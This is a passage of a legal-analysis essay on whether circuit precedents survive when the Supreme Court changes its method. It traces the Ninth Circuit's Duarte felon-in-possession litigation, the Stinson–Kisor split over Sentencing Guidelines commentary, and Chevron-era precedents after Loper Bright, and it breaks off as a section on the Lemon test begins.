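Judge Bea, joined by Judge VanDyke, ruled for Duarte on 9 May 2024 in the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Duarte* (2024). Under *Miller v. Gammie*, the panel could disregard *Vongxay* only if that decision's reasoning was clearly irreconcilable with *Bruen*, and Bea gave two separate grounds for finding that it was.

Bea's first reason was that the *Vongxay* panel had skipped steps that *Bruen* requires. A higher court's "mode of analysis" binds Ninth Circuit panels, and Second Amendment analysis now starts with the text and then turns to history. The *Vongxay* panel had not asked whether a felon is one of "the people", and it had not made the government produce a comparable historical law. The panel could not have followed requirements set twelve years later, but Bea thought that made no difference. He relied on *United States v. Slade*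 (2017), in which the circuit dropped a precedent about a state criminal statute because the earlier panel had skipped a step that the Supreme Court later required.

Bea's other ground was that none of the reasons the *Vongxay* panel did give was still valid. *Younger* rested on the view that individuals have no right to bear arms, which the Court had rejected in *Heller* and again in *Bruen*. The two Fifth Circuit decisions rested on means-end scrutiny. The *Vongxay* panel had not applied that scrutiny itself, but Bea thought it had adopted their reasoning by citing them with approval. The remaining reason was the footnote in *Heller*, whose list of presumptively lawful measures also includes bans on guns in "sensitive places" such as schools. When New York tried in *Bruen* to defend its law as a rule about sensitive places, the Court asked for historical evidence and found none for treating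 all of Manhattan as one. Bea saw no reason to exempt one item on the list from a test the Court had applied to another.

The government answered that the Court had endorsed *Vongxay*'s conclusion, because in *Bruen* it described the right fourteen times as belonging to "law-abiding" citizens. Bea replied that a precedent whose reasoning is no longer valid does not bind, even if its conclusion is correct. He also doubted that the Court would settle the rights of some twenty million people with a passing adjective, in a case where nobody's criminal record was at issue.

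Having concluded that *Vongxay* no longer bound it, the majority applied *Bruen*'s method. Duarte was a citizen, so he was one of "the people". Vandalism was probably a misdemeanour at the founding, and possessing a gun as a felon was not a crime anywhere in the country until 1938. The government had offered no evidence about founding-era equivalents of his other offences. The panel therefore vacated his conviction.

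### Judge Smith's dissent: the holding survives

Judge Milan Smith would have decided the case under *Vongxay*, which Duarte agreed was on point. He started from the stricter wording in *Lair* and thought a panel could easily apply *Vongxay* without contradicting *Bruen*.

In Smith's view, a new test does not by itself cancel earlier decisions. *Miller* is about the theory of a precedent, so the analysis "turns on function, not form". He read *Slade* as a case in which the Supreme Court had rejected an older panel's assumption about the law. The *Vongxay* panel had treated felons as outside the right, and Smith thought the Court had not rejected that view and had, if anything, endorsed it.

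He also denied that the methods were so different. The Court wrote in *Bruen* that it was applying the test from *Heller*, and the *Vongxay* panel had decided its case after *Heller* and had looked at some history. The Court rejected only means-end scrutiny, which the *Vongxay* panel never used. The panel had mentioned the Fifth Circuit cases only as examples. The 2016 panel had already rejected the argument that *Vongxay* undermined its own holding by citing *Younger*, and had told the defendant to ask for rehearing en banc if he thought *Vongxay* conflicted with *Heller*.

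Smith also noted that three of the six justices in the *Bruen* majority wrote or joined separate opinions saying that the ruling left earlier limits on gun rights undisturbed. Justice Alito said it "decides nothing about who may lawfully possess a firearm". Smith wrote that any remaining doubt favours the circuit's precedent, because the party who wants to avoid it has to show that it conflicts with the later ruling. He expected the Supreme Court to take up the felon ban before long and thought it was not a circuit judge's job to guess how it would rule.

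Smith has the better argument about *Younger*. *Heller* came two years before *Vongxay*, so the conflict between them was an error from the start, not the result of an intervening decision, and the Court only repeated the point in *Bruen*. Bea's argument from *Slade* is stronger, because the opinion, as he quoted it, criticizes the earlier panel for failing to consider a required question. The Alito sentence helps Smith less than it first seems. If the Court decided nothing in *Bruen* about who may possess a gun, it did not endorse *Vongxay* either. But under the circuit's rule a precedent needs no endorsement to stay in force, which is perhaps enough for Smith to win on this narrower ground.

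The judges also disagreed about the test itself. Bea quoted descriptions of *Miller* as a "flexible approach", and Smith quoted descriptions of it as a "high standard", both from binding Ninth Circuit opinions.

### Rahimi and the rehearing

The Supreme Court decided *United States v. Rahimi* in June 2024, six weeks after the panel's ruling. The Court upheld a neighbouring part of the same statute, which disarms people under certain domestic-violence restraining orders, and reversed a Fifth Circuit decision that had struck it down. It said that a modern gun law must be consistent with the principles behind historical gun laws but does not need a "historical twin". It also repeated that bans on gun possession by felons are "presumptively lawful".

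On 17 July 2024 Chief Judge Murguia announced that a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges had voted to rehear Duarte's appeal. The order, *United States v. Duarte* (2024), vacated the panel opinion, so *Vongxay* governed the circuit again while the case was pending. VanDyke dissented, complaining that the circuit reheard every case in which a panel upheld a Second Amendment claim. On 2 August the court asked both sides to brief the effect of *Rahimi* (*United States v. Steven Duarte*, 2024).

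The en banc Ninth Circuit affirmed the conviction on 9 May 2025, a year to the day after the panel had vacated it. Judge Wardlaw wrote the majority opinion in *USA v. Duarte* (2025) for seven of the eleven judges. The other four agreed that the conviction should be affirmed, or could have been, but for different reasons. Judges Nelson and Ikuta would have affirmed because Duarte had raised his argument too late and could not show plain error. Judge VanDyke agreed with that approach and urged the court to abolish the circuit's exceptions to plain-error review. Because the majority left those exceptions in place, he went on to the Second Amendment question and dissented on it. The court overruled one of the exceptions eight months later in *Gomez*.

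### What the en banc court said about Vongxay

Wardlaw's opinion addresses *Vongxay* in its section on whether *Bruen* disturbed the assurances in *Heller*. She wrote that *Bruen* and *Rahimi* "support Vongxay's holding", and concluded that the holding "remains consistent with" the Supreme Court's account of the right. Her reasons overlap with Smith's. The Court had derived its new test from *Heller* and had referred throughout to law-abiding citizens. Six justices, counting the three dissenters, had said in *Bruen* that the limits announced in *Heller* still stood. The Court had also approved state licensing systems that run background checks, which exist largely to stop felons from buying guns. Finally, it had repeated the assurance in *Rahimi*.

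She did not apply the "clearly irreconcilable" test, and she mentioned *Miller* only when describing what the panel had done. She did not need the test, since an en banc court can keep or overrule a panel's precedent as it sees fit. As a result, the court never said whether Bea or Smith had understood a panel's duty correctly. She also called Duarte's challenge under *Bruen* "an issue of first impression" for the circuit, which fits poorly with the idea that *Vongxay* had already answered it.

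After saying that *Vongxay*'s holding was sound, the court applied *Bruen*'s method anyway, and in doing so discarded part of *Vongxay*'s reasoning. The government relied on *Vongxay*'s passage about virtuous citizens to argue that felons are not among "the people". The court disagreed and held that Duarte "is one of 'the people' who enjoys Second Amendment rights". That holding is hard to reconcile with *Vongxay*'s statement that felons are categorically different from those who have the right, which Wardlaw had quoted with apparent approval nine pages earlier. It also contradicts Smith, who had written that felons are excluded from the right.

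The government won on history instead, because the court found two traditions and thought either was enough. First, legislatures at the founding could punish serious crimes, including nonviolent ones such as forgery and horse theft, with death and the loss of all property, so they could also impose the lesser penalty of taking away a person's guns. Duarte objected that many founding-era felons did not face execution and that far more crimes are felonies now. The court answered that the legislatures' power mattered, whether or not they used all of it. Second, legislatures could disarm whole groups they considered dangerous, such as Catholics who would not renounce their faith, people who refused loyalty oaths during the Revolution and, in thirteen states in the late nineteenth century, "tramps". The court acknowledged that many of these laws came from prejudice and would be unconstitutional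 today on other grounds.

Judge Collins thought neither tradition was sufficient alone, but that together they justified the ban.

VanDyke defended the panel's view. He thought *Vongxay* bore no relation to the method in *Bruen*, and he accused the court of building its gun law on "throwaway lines and footnotes". He argued that a presumption must be rebuttable, yet the majority had turned "presumptively lawful" into always lawful. He also wanted the court to tell panels that older decisions using a different method of analysis no longer bind them, but the majority did not do so. Later in 2025, a Ninth Circuit panel used pre-*Bruen* circuit precedent to reject a challenge to the federal restrictions on machine guns, according to a case list kept by Everytown Law, which litigates in favour of gun regulation.

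### The same question in other circuits

Other circuits had their own pre-*Bruen* decisions upholding the felon ban, and they also disagreed about whether these were still good law.

The Eleventh Circuit kept its precedent in *United States v. Dubois* (2024). Its test is even more demanding than the one in *Townsend*, because a later Supreme Court decision must also "demolish" and "eviscerate" each of the precedent's "fundamental props." The court held that *Bruen* did not meet this test because it concerned New York's licensing law. In January 2025 the Supreme Court vacated the judgment so that the circuit could consider *Rahimi*. The Eleventh Circuit reinstated its decision in June because it thought *Rahimi* had not displaced the precedent either.

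The Tenth Circuit took nearly the same path in the case of Melynda Vincent, who had passed a fake cheque for $498.12 at a grocery store. In 2023 it wrote that it could not abandon its precedent merely because *Bruen* might have undermined it. The abrogation had to be indisputable and "pellucid", and the court thought the Supreme Court's approval of background checks weighed against finding abrogation. The Supreme Court vacated that judgment too after *Rahimi*, and in 2025 the Tenth Circuit readopted its earlier analysis.

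The Fifth Circuit gave up its precedent. In its 2023 ruling in Rahimi's case, it said the Supreme Court had "expressly repudiated" the means-end scrutiny on which the Fifth Circuit's older gun decisions relied. The *Vongxay* panel had cited those decisions for support, so the precedent that the en banc Ninth Circuit defended in 2025 relied on cases the Fifth Circuit no longer followed. The Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit's result in *Rahimi* in 2024 but did not revive means-end scrutiny. Later that year, in *United States v. Diaz*, the Fifth Circuit again treated its pre-*Bruen* law as displaced and examined the history afresh. Diaz still lost because founding-era law had punished theft, a crime like his earlier felony, with death.

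| Circuit | Its pre-*Bruen* precedent | What happened to the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Third | Displaced | Succeeded for a man who had lied to obtain food stamps (2024) |
| Fifth | Displaced | Failed, but other felons may succeed (2024) |
| Sixth | Displaced | Failed because the defendant's record showed he was dangerous; others may succeed (2024) |
| Ninth | Holding "remains consistent" with the Supreme Court's cases | Failed for all felons (2025) |
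| Tenth | Still binding, before and after *Rahimi* | Failed for all felons (2023, 2025) |
| Eleventh | Still binding, before and after *Rahimi* | Failed for all felons (2024, 2025) |

The wording of the circuits' tests predicts these results fairly well. The Third and Sixth Circuits require only a conflict or an inconsistency, and they dropped their precedents. The Tenth and Eleventh require much more and kept theirs. The Fifth is the exception because it dropped its precedent despite saying that a Supreme Court decision must "unequivocally overrule" a precedent.

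The circuits in the table that kept their precedent also uphold the ban for every felon, while those that dropped it now judge felons at least partly by what they did. But a court can uphold the ban for all felons without its old precedent, as the Eighth Circuit did in *United States v. Jackson* (2024). It relied on the Supreme Court's assurances and its own reading of history, much as Wardlaw did.

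### Does a result survive the method that produced it?

If a precedent's result stops binding once a higher court rejects the method behind it, litigants get the full benefit of the new method. The *Vongxay* panel never made the government prove anything about history, and as long as its holding binds panels, no defendant can make the government do so. The drawback is disruption. Nearly every circuit had used the two-step approach since *Heller*, so in June 2022 panels across the country would have lost most of their Second Amendment precedents at once, including many that the new method would have confirmed.

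Letting each result stand until the Supreme Court contradicts it avoids this, but it leaves some results untested indefinitely because the Court takes so few cases. Under the Eleventh Circuit's test, a new method that the Court announces in a case about licences has little effect on a precedent about felons, however general the Court's language.

As a compromise, a panel could keep an old result that passes the new test, but it would have to do the whole analysis to know whether the result passes, so the precedent would save it no work. The answer would also depend on which judges assessed the history. Bea and Wardlaw both asked whether tradition supports disarming Duarte and reached opposite conclusions, although Wardlaw had the more permissive guidance of *Rahimi*.

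Losing a precedent only reopens the question it settled, so dropping *Vongxay* would not in itself "uproot" a longstanding ban, as Smith feared it would. In *Miller*, the en banc court discarded *Babcock* but left the social workers free to claim immunity again under the new approach. Bea made a similar point, writing that if a tradition of disarming felons exists, *Bruen* would require courts to uphold the ban. Under the panel's decision, the government could no longer win without proving that tradition.

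*Miller*'s wording favours Bea on the general question, because it compares the reasoning of two decisions and not their results. But the felon ban is a poor test of the point. In most fields, a court that replaces a method says nothing about particular results reached under the old one, whereas here several justices endorsed this result when the Supreme Court announced its method. The Court can also protect old results as a group, as it did in *Loper Bright* (2024) for its past rulings on agency powers. A panel that follows such signals is obeying the Court, even if they are technically dicta. The en banc ruling therefore only weakly supports keeping an older decision that the Supreme Court has never mentioned.

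### Reaction, and the Supreme Court since

*En Banc Ninth Circuit Upholds Felon-in-Possession Ban Under Rahimi*, a 2026 *Harvard Law Review* comment, criticises the court's historical analysis but not its treatment of precedent. It reports without evaluation that the majority held *Vongxay* "had not been abrogated", a firmer phrase than Wardlaw used. It argues that the court asked only how and why earlier legislatures had disarmed people, and should also have asked whom they disarmed. Because most of section 922(g) disarms named groups, the comment says, a court should look for historical laws that disarmed a comparable group. Otherwise Congress could disarm any group by labelling it dangerous. The comment compares this with New York's failed attempt to call Manhattan a sensitive place, and predicts that the Supreme Court would reject it too.

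This is a fair criticism of the second tradition the court relied on, since Catholics and tramps have little in common with people convicted of vandalism. It is weaker against the first, which concerned people who had committed serious crimes. Collins required a historical basis for disarming the group itself and still upheld the ban, so asking "who" might not have changed the outcome.

The Supreme Court refused Duarte's request to review the decision on 20 January 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Duarte v. United States*. The justices turned away three other felons' petitions the same day. The Washington Times (2026) reported that they had considered the gun petitions for weeks and gave no explanation. A refusal of review is not a ruling on the merits, so the Court neither approved the en banc decision nor addressed *Vongxay*.

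In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided two related cases, both summarised in the Federal Docket's *Firearm Offenses*. In *United States v. Hemani* it ruled against another part of section 922(g), the ban on gun possession by unlawful drug users. In *Wolford v. Lopez* it struck down, by six votes to three, a Hawaii law restricting guns on private property open to the public. The Ninth Circuit had upheld the Hawaii law, and VanDyke had cited that decision in *Duarte* as an example of his court's weak reading of *Bruen*.

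Neither case was about felons. On 13 October the Court declined to consider whether the Tenth Circuit's position on nonviolent felons conflicts with the drug-user ruling (Quinlan, 2026, *Justices Decline Review Of Gun Ban For Cannabis Felony*). Other petitions were pending, and the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 9/21/2026* (2026) had listed 57 firearms cases for one conference in late September and four on the felon ban for the next.

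A felon in the Ninth Circuit can now argue that *Duarte* cannot be reconciled with *Hemani*, an intervening decision, just as Duarte argued that *Vongxay* could not be reconciled with *Bruen*. His task would be harder than Duarte's because the en banc court said that either of its two historical traditions was enough to uphold the ban, so he would have to show that *Hemani* clearly conflicts with both.

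## Official agency readings after Kisor and Loper Bright

Federal agencies also officially interpret the law, and for decades the Supreme Court required judges to accept many of their interpretations. The Court limited one such duty in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) and abolished another in *Loper Bright* (2024). Each ruling left lower courts with many older decisions that had relied on the rule it changed. The Court explained how to treat those decisions in *Loper Bright* but said almost nothing about them in *Kisor*, and seven years after *Kisor* the circuits still disagreed about one of the most important.

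### Notes that bind judges

Most of the Sentencing Guidelines come with commentary, notes that explain their terms. The Sentencing Commission, an independent body within the judicial branch, writes both the guidelines and the commentary. It must put a new guideline out for public comment and send it to Congress at least 180 days before it takes effect. The law requires neither step for commentary, though the Commission has often taken both.

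A note to a sentencing guideline can add months to a sentence. One guideline raises the range for certain gun offences if the weapon can accept a "large capacity magazine", which the note, rather than the guideline itself, defines as one that holds more than 15 rounds. Francisco Lucas's sentence in the Ninth Circuit depended on that figure.

The Supreme Court decided how much weight the Sentencing Commission's commentary on its guidelines carries in *Stinson v. United States* (1993). A trial judge had treated Terry Stinson as a career offender because he considered possessing a gun as a felon a "crime of violence". The Commission then added a note excluding that offense, but the Eleventh Circuit refused to follow it. The Supreme Court sided with Stinson, holding that commentary explaining a guideline is "authoritative" unless it violates the Constitution or a federal statute, is inconsistent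 with the guideline, or is a plainly erroneous reading of it.

*Brief for the United States Supporting Vacatur* (Sauer, Duva and colleagues, 2026) traces that standard to *Bowles v. Seminole Rock* (1945), which gave an agency's reading of its own regulation "controlling weight unless it is plainly erroneous or inconsistent with the regulation". The *Stinson* Court compared guidelines to regulations and commentary to an agency's explanation of its regulations, but conceded that "the analogy is not precise".

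In *Kisor*, a veteran challenged the Department of Veterans Affairs' reading of one of its own regulations. The Court declined to overrule *Seminole Rock* but limited it. A judge must first use every ordinary tool of legal interpretation, and may defer to the agency only if the regulation is still "genuinely ambiguous". The agency's reading must also be reasonable. The Court cited *Stinson* once, in a footnote listing sixteen decisions that had applied *Seminole Rock*, and did not mention the Sentencing Commission.

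*Stinson* took its standard from *Seminole Rock*, which the Court narrowed in *Kisor*, so the question is whether *Stinson*'s standard changed too. A similar question arises when one statute refers to another that Congress later amends, because the reference may mean the old text or the current one. If *Stinson* kept the 1993 version, a commentary note binds the judge even when the guideline is clear, unless the two are inconsistent. If the standard changed with *Kisor*, the note binds only when the guideline is genuinely ambiguous.

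### Twelve days in the Fourth Circuit

Two Fourth Circuit panels gave opposite answers in January 2022. *United States v. Lenair Moses* (2022), the Fourth Circuit's order refusing to rehear the second case, includes three opinions about the conflict.

*United States v. Campbell*, decided on 7 January, concerned whether an attempt counts as a "controlled substance offense". Two earlier convictions for such offences can make a defendant a career offender. The guideline's definition lists acts such as making, importing and distributing drugs, and a note adds attempts. The panel unanimously refused to count an attempt. It found the note plainly inconsistent with the definition and therefore not binding even under *Stinson*. It added that *Kisor* removed any doubt, because the definition unambiguously left attempts out.

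*United States v. Moses* followed on 19 January. Judge Niemeyer, joined by a visiting trial judge, held that "Stinson continues to apply unaltered by Kisor". He relied on the direct-application rule, because *Stinson* was about Guidelines commentary and *Kisor* was not. Both sides had agreed that *Kisor* applied. The majority did not mention *Campbell*, although Judge King's partial dissent pointed out the conflict.

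In the Fourth Circuit, when two published panel opinions directly conflict, the earlier one binds until the en banc court or the Supreme Court overrules it. This rule favours *Campbell*, the earlier decision. The Supreme Court had decided *Kisor* before either case, so no intervening decision excused the *Moses* panel from following *Campbell*. But if Niemeyer was right about the direct-application rule, the *Campbell* panel had misunderstood its duty to follow Supreme Court precedent, and the circuit's rule required later panels to repeat the mistake until one of those courts corrected it.

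On 23 March the circuit voted nine to five against rehearing. Niemeyer, the only judge in the majority to explain his vote, saw "some tension" between the two opinions but doubted that they irreconcilably conflicted. The *Campbell* panel had based its result on *Stinson* and discussed *Kisor* only conditionally. Since both panels had applied *Stinson*, he thought the court should wait for a case where choosing between *Stinson* and *Kisor* would change the outcome, and he said he would welcome the Supreme Court's advice.

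Judge Motz, who had sat on the *Campbell* panel, answered that the panel's discussion of *Kisor* was an alternative holding (a second sufficient reason for the result) and that alternative holdings bind. She also pointed out that the circuit had used "irreconcilable conflict" and "direct conflict" interchangeably when it adopted the earliest-opinion rule. Judge Wynn was harsher, and thought that if *Campbell*'s treatment of *Kisor* was unnecessary, *Moses*'s was even more so, since no party there had disputed the point. He noted that the Congressional Research Service and Bloomberg Law had already reported, wrongly in his view, that *Moses* created a split with other circuits. He also recalled that Niemeyer had once opposed the earliest-opinion rule partly because the court could "always resolve intra-circuit splits by en banc rehearings".

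Motz and Wynn have the better argument about the circuit's own law. A panel that spends nearly four pages on a second ground and says it makes the result "indisputable" has decided that ground too. Niemeyer's wish to wait is easier to defend, because King had agreed with the result in *Moses* and a rehearing would probably not have changed the sentence. But waiting left trial judges to choose between two published opinions. The Supreme Court declined to hear *Lenair Moses v. United States*, according to the docket.

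### Dupree and Vargas

When the Fifth Circuit surveyed the other circuits in 2023, it cited five that had applied *Kisor* to the commentary and five that still followed *Stinson*. The Fourth Circuit was on both lists, the first for *Campbell* and the second for *Moses*.

The Eleventh Circuit's en banc decision in *United States v. Dupree* (2023) is a leading example of the first group. The court held that "the only way to harmonize the two cases" was to apply *Kisor*'s limits to *Stinson*. It reasoned that the Supreme Court adopted the *Seminole Rock* test in *Stinson* and explained in *Kisor* what that test requires, so a judge applying *Stinson* must use the test as explained in *Kisor*. On this view, no court has overruled *Stinson*, and the direct-application rule does not apply.

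The Fifth Circuit, also en banc, took the opposite view in *United States v. Vargas* (2023). Andres Vargas had tried to buy five kilograms of cocaine from an undercover agent and pleaded guilty to conspiracy. One of his two earlier drug convictions was also for conspiracy. The note counts conspiracies, which the definition does not mention. The note raised his sentencing range from 100–125 months to 188–235 months, and he received 188. The Eleventh Circuit had held in *Dupree* that the definition excludes conspiracies, so in Georgia he would have faced the lower range.

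Eleven of the sixteen judges agreed that *Stinson* still bound them. Judge Duncan's opinion gave three reasons.

One argument that *Kisor* left *Stinson* intact is that the footnote citing *Stinson* did not criticise it, only four justices joined that part of the opinion, and a majority elsewhere refused to overrule the "long line of precedents" to which *Stinson* belongs. This argument is weaker than it looks, because *Seminole Rock* belongs to the same line, and the Court narrowed it in the same opinion while declining to overrule it. The footnote also gives the opposing view some support by listing *Stinson* among the decisions that apply *Seminole Rock*.

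Duncan next argued that the two doctrines had never been the same. *Seminole Rock* required deference only when a regulation's meaning was in doubt. But the Court wrote in *Stinson* that commentary gives concrete guidance on how "even unambiguous guidelines" apply in practice, and it let the Commission adopt a reading that contradicts earlier court decisions. This is his best argument, because applying *Kisor* would leave little of the statement about unambiguous guidelines. Sauer and colleagues, who represent the government, reply that letting a note override clear text is a "caricature" of *Seminole Rock*, and that the limits the Court described in *Kisor* were always part of the doctrine. The sentence in *Stinson* could also mean only that a note can illustrate a clear rule without changing it.

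Finally, the Commission differs from ordinary agencies. It sits in the judicial branch, at least three of its seven members must be federal judges, and it writes for judges rather than the public. Duncan added that consistent sentencing is one of the Commission's main purposes, and that judges would apply the notes less consistently if they first had to decide whether each guideline was ambiguous. All this is true, but the Court knew most of it in 1993 and still compared the Commission to an agency.

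The direct-application rule does not clearly cover this situation, in which the Court redefined a standard that the precedent had borrowed. The Fifth Circuit seems to have a slightly better view of a lower court's duty, because *Stinson* concerned notes to the same career-offender guideline and the Court has never said that *Stinson*'s words mean something else. The Eleventh Circuit's reading makes the law more coherent, but a lower court that follows it must be confident that the Court was explaining *Stinson* in *Kisor*, which barely mentions it.

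The choice between *Stinson* and *Kisor* matters less than the circuit split suggests. The federal defenders' *SCOTUS to Decide Effect of Kisor on Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) quotes *Stinson* as saying that a commentary note is inconsistent with a guideline if "following one will result in violating the dictates of the other". Under that same test, the Fifth Circuit thought a note could add conspiracies to a definition that doesn't mention them, while the *Campbell* panel thought a note could not add attempts. Six Fifth Circuit judges also said they would have followed the conspiracy note even under *Kisor*.

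The Commission fixed the specific problem with an amendment that took effect in November 2023 and moved attempts and conspiracies into the text of the guideline. But the Commission had no power to decide how much deference judges owe to the rest of the commentary.

### The Supreme Court takes the question

The Supreme Court refused to review *Vargas* in 2024. On 20 April 2026, almost seven years after *Kisor*, it agreed to decide whether *Stinson* still states the correct rule, as its docket in *Kendrick Jarrell Beaird, Petitioner v. United States* (2025) shows. According to the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA to SCOTUS* (2026), six circuits still applied *Stinson* in July. The group wants the Court to overrule that decision.

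Beaird pleaded guilty in Texas to possessing a gun as a felon. The judge applied the note's 15-round threshold to his 17-round magazine and sentenced him to 72 months. Both sides think the Fifth Circuit was wrong, according to the Solicitor General's *Motion of the United States for Divided Oral Argument* (2026). Beaird mainly argues that judges owe the notes no deference at all. The government would keep *Stinson* but read it in light of *Kisor*, and it doubts that Beaird would get a different sentence. Because neither side defends the Fifth Circuit's rule, the Supreme Court appointed an outside lawyer, Anthony Dick, to defend it.

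Dick, Aboutorabi and Grandpre (2026), in *Brief of Court-Appointed Amicus Curiae Anthony J. Dick*, argue from the sentencing statute, in which Congress expressly authorised the Commission to issue "policy statements" on applying the guidelines. They treat the commentary as an exercise of that power. They argue that the limits in *Kisor* belong to a different kind of case, in which courts merely presume that Congress wanted an agency to resolve ambiguities. They add that judges have been free to depart from the guidelines since *Booker*, so deferring to the Commission's explanation of its own advice does little harm. They also note that the Court in *Loper Bright* called ambiguity an unworkable test for deciding when to defer. If so, extending *Kisor* would spread a test that the Court has since rejected for statutes, and *Kisor* is itself arguably an undermined precedent. Lower courts must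 still apply it to agencies' readings of their own regulations, for the reason the Fifth Circuit gave for applying *Stinson*.

The Court heard argument on 13 October 2026. Most justices appeared reluctant to end deference, according to Balls & Strikes' *Neil Seems Gorsuch Distressed That No One Wants To Overhaul Criminal Sentencing* (2026), a report from a site often critical of the Court's conservatives. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished *Loper Bright* as a case about executive agencies, whereas the Commission is part of the judicial branch and "issues non-binding advice". Justice Gorsuch asked, "Isn't it a topsy-turvy world where commentary is binding but the guidelines aren't?" He feared a "pretty big hole" in *Loper Bright*, a worry that his colleagues did not seem to share, as Buehler (2026) reported in *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?*

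Questions at argument do not reliably predict a ruling, and the justices' scepticism about Beaird's position does not show which of the other two positions they prefer. The docket recorded no decision by 2 December 2026. If the Court keeps *Stinson* as it was in 1993, the circuits that tried to harmonise the cases will have given the commentary too little weight for years, whereas if it adopts the government's view, the other circuits will have given the commentary too much.

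### What Loper Bright left standing

*Seminole Rock* and *Kisor* concern agencies' readings of their own regulations, while *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) governed their readings of statutes. Under *Chevron*, a judge asked whether the statute clearly answered the question. If it did not, she had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency that administered it, even if she would have read the statute differently. In *Chevron*, the Court let the Environmental Protection Agency treat a whole industrial plant as a single source of pollution under the Clean Air Act.

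The Supreme Court expressly overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* on 28 June 2024. Judges must now use their own judgement about what a statute means. But forty years of decisions had relied on *Chevron*, and many held only that an agency's reading was reasonable.

In a passage quoted by Nash (2025), the Court said that *Loper Bright* did not "call into question prior cases that relied on the Chevron framework". Those cases' holdings that "specific agency actions are lawful", including the Clean Air Act holding in *Chevron*, are "still subject to statutory stare decisis". This is the especially strong form of stare decisis that the Court applies to its interpretations of statutes, on the theory that Congress can amend a statute if it dislikes the result.

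The passage preserves holdings that earlier courts reached by deferring under *Chevron*, although judges may no longer defer that way in new cases. Statutory stare decisis still allows overruling those holdings for a strong enough reason. But the Court said, as quoted in the Yale Journal on Regulation, that reliance on *Chevron* alone is "not enough to justify overruling a statutory precedent", because pointing to that reliance amounts to saying that the earlier court was wrong.

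It is less clear how much of an earlier decision counts as a holding that a specific action is lawful. The Federal Communications Commission has repeatedly changed its position on whether federal law treats broadband as a telecommunications service, a classification that would allow much stricter regulation. Under *Chevron*, the D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's 2015 order adopting that classification and, in 2019, the agency's later order reversing it. Both holdings can stand if each covers only the order before the court, but not if they are readings of the statute, which courts now treat as having a single best meaning. In January 2025 a Sixth Circuit panel, which the D.C. Circuit's decisions had never bound, rejected a new version of the stricter rule, observing that it no longer owed the agency the deference that the D.C. Circuit had given.

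### Chevron-era precedents in the circuits

The passage is also unclear about the circuits' own precedents. "Statutory stare decisis" describes how the Supreme Court treats its past decisions, but a circuit panel is bound by the law of the circuit and lacks the Court's discretion to overrule an earlier decision.

Judge Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit addressed this in an immigration case described in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Eleventh Circuit Immigration Decision Joins Debate Over Stare Decisis After Loper Bright*. He concluded, "[c]ounterintuitive though the conclusion may be", that an earlier circuit decision, *Pierre*, still bound the court even though it had expressly based its reading of the law on *Chevron*. In his view, the Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron* only prospectively, and *Loper Bright* did not undermine *Pierre* enough to displace it under the circuit's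 rule. This is consistent with the circuit's decision to keep its felon-gun precedent after *Bruen*. Newsom acknowledged that the passage "has vexed the lower courts", which disagree about which holdings it covers.

In *Yanez Piedra*, the Fourth Circuit was less willing to extend an old decision. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Yanez Piedra and Statutory Stare Decisis After Loper Bright*, the government argued that the circuit had already applied an immigration ruling called *Pickering* and had to do so again. Judge Richardson rejected the argument because the earlier case involved a different agency, a different provision of the immigration statute and different facts. In a footnote, he listed several ways to read the Supreme Court's passage. One gives broad precedential effect to the reasoning of a *Chevron*-era decision, and on that reading the government would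 have had a much better argument. The Foundation is an advocacy group with its own views on agency power, but its account of the judge's grounds is specific.

The Sixth Circuit appears to take an exceptionally narrow view of what counts as a *Chevron*-era holding, according to Setzer's *The Narrow View of Chevron Stare Decisis*. A narrow view fits the Supreme Court's phrase "specific agency actions". It also lets a circuit keep the precedent but reject the same reading of the statute when the agency uses it in a new rule.

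Some circuit law falls outside the *Loper Bright* passage that preserves earlier decisions upholding specific agency actions. A general rule that a circuit adopted out of deference is not, on its face, a holding that a particular agency action was lawful. OCWR's *Loper Bright in Action* (2025), an outline from the office that enforces workplace law in Congress, lists *Metropolitan Area EMS Authority* as a case in which the end of *Chevron* deference changed a circuit rule based on it.

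The strength of a surviving precedent also depends on the circuit. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the First, Second, Ninth, Eleventh and Federal Circuits have given their own statutory precedents heightened protection to varying degrees, while the en banc Fifth and D.C. Circuits have declined to do so. A *Chevron*-era decision is therefore easier to overrule in the D.C. Circuit, which hears many of the challenges to federal regulations. According to the essay, far more regulations will be at risk if appeals courts limit the heightened protection to Supreme Court precedents. The government counted seventy Supreme Court decisions that had relied on *Chevron*, and agencies had lost between a quarter and a third of them.

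These disagreements are real, but they are much smaller than the ones the passage prevented. A precedent that accepts an agency's reading merely because it is reasonable rests on reasoning that plainly conflicts with *Loper Bright*. Without the passage, a Ninth Circuit panel that read *Miller v. Gammie* as Judge Bea did in *Duarte* could have discarded every such precedent in the circuit, while the Eleventh Circuit kept nearly all of its own. The passage makes the old result reconcilable with *Loper Bright*, because the Supreme Court said there that the result can stand even though its reasoning cannot. The *Duarte* judges disagreed about whether a result survives when the method that produced it is rejected, and the Supreme Court answered that question for this whole class of cases.

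A comparable sentence in *Kisor* would have been easier to write, because it would have concerned only *Stinson*, which the justices had already listed in a footnote. They could have said that *Stinson* was unaffected, that its standard now included the new limits, or that the question was open and lower courts should follow *Stinson* until told otherwise. Even the last option would have settled *Campbell* and *Moses*.

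The Court may face the problem again in *Beaird*. *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary* (Bantz, 2026) reported that some justices asked whether a ruling against deference would let thousands of defendants seek new sentences. If the Court changes *Stinson*, it could say in the same opinion which circuit precedents on the commentary notes remain binding.

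## The Lemon test: a Supreme Court precedent abandoned without being overruled

In 2022 the Supreme Court faulted the Ninth Circuit for still applying *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971), which gave judges a test for deciding whether government has become too involved with religion. Justices had criticised the test for decades, and the Court had sometimes ignored it but had never overruled it. The direct-application rule therefore seemed to require the Ninth Circuit to apply the test, and in 1989 the Court had rebuked the Fifth Circuit for giving up one of its precedents too soon.

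### A test that kept coming back

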